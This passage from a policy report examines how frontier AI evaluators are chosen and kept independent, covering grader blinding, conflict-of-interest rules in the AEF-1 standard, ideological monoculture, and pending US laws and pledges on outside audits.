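AVERI could also blind the graders by running several developers' models on the same prompts, then removing the names and shuffling the answers before grading. Graders might still recognise a model by its style, much as the pathologists could recognise the rats given a high dose of dioxin. Even imperfect blinding would make it harder to favour one company, though it wouldn't help with a grader who is too hard or too easy on AI in general.

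### Who may serve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between the industry and auditing. It also calls for standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Kalkar and colleagues, following Stosz and colleagues (2025), add that people should not take part in evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it. They would also stop IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as American law has restricted what financial auditors can sell since Enron.

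The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist. Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman finds five gaps in it.

The gap with the clearest consequences concerns jobs. The checklist covers evaluators who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not those who recently left or consulted for the company or are considering a job offer. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and METR still correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

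AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let the assessment continue. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, a financial tie to a developer's rival could make an evaluator harsher, and rules written with lenient evaluators in mind can easily fail to cover that risk.

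Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, that it can't stop a developer from using future access to influence evaluators, and that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. To illustrate the family problem, he imagines a man who gives his sister his shares in an AI company, leaves to found an evaluation organisation, and then evaluates the company. No specific question on the checklist covers this case.

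AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator would report most of these ties under it. METR disclosed the job talks, which is how Bak-Coleman knows about them. But this requirement depends on evaluators noticing their own conflicts, which people are often bad at. A specific question about the past four years would be easy to add.

Excluding everyone who answered "yes" to the question would be much harder. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Bak-Coleman cites a more flexible rule from American heart specialists, who let an expert with a relevant tie help discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, an AI evaluator who had recently left OpenAI could explain how its training works to an evaluation team but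 take no part in the team's verdict.

#### Shared beliefs

All these rules deal mainly with money and jobs. Kalkar and colleagues say disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. They leave that problem to further research. They cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that evaluators often share social networks and schools of thought with developers' employees, which could produce a "monoculture".

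A rule against strong beliefs would be hard to write. Evaluators could list their shares on a form, but if the form asked them to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, most of the answers would come from people who had thought about the question. Excluding people with high estimates would remove many specialists, while a rule against low estimates would make the remaining evaluators' views even more alike.

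Kalkar and colleagues propose testing AI evaluators with cases whose answers are already known, which might expose biased judgement whatever its cause. Forensic laboratories test their staff this way, and can mix the test cases into routine work so that nobody knows which they are. An AI evaluator might receive the records of a system with a planted fault, or of a harmless system that looks alarming. Consistently missing planted faults would suggest leniency, and consistently condemning harmless systems would suggest alarmism. But nobody has tried this on AI evaluators, and a catastrophic risk of known size is much harder to construct than a fault in a set of records.

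### What the law requires

Most of the new American measures create or require outside evaluators without taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

| Measure | Status | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Reported as enacted September 2026, but accounts conflict | The state designates IVOs, but no developer has to use one |
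| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026, not enacted as of October | Assessments every six months by licensed IVOs |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Companies pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators |

Illinois has the strongest of these laws. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* says that developers above a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission the audits and publish summaries. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. Much will depend on how Illinois interprets financial independence, since developers commission the auditors. Auditors of company accounts are supposed to be independent of the clients who pay them, and a similar interpretation in Illinois would allow Apollo's fees. A stricter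 interpretation might allow only evaluators funded like METR.

The two accounts of California's SB 813 are hard to reconcile. An AI Frontiers essay says that the bill failed, and that it would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private body accredited by the attorney general. Kalkar and colleagues list SB 813 as enacted in September, with a state agency designating independent verification organizations based on their expertise, independence and methods. Legislators may have rewritten the bill after the essay described it, but neither source mentions this. Kalkar and colleagues also list a companion law, AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

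The FRONTIER AI Act would go further than any state law, with assessments twice a year by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The word "imminent" leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement, so two evaluators could agree on how likely a disaster was and still disagree about whether the government should step in.

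The White House Accord is voluntary. According to Anthropic, a signatory, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November pilots as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge of 12 September. Kalkar and colleagues see the Accord as endorsing the system in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators, and warn that this could undermine the value of IVOs.
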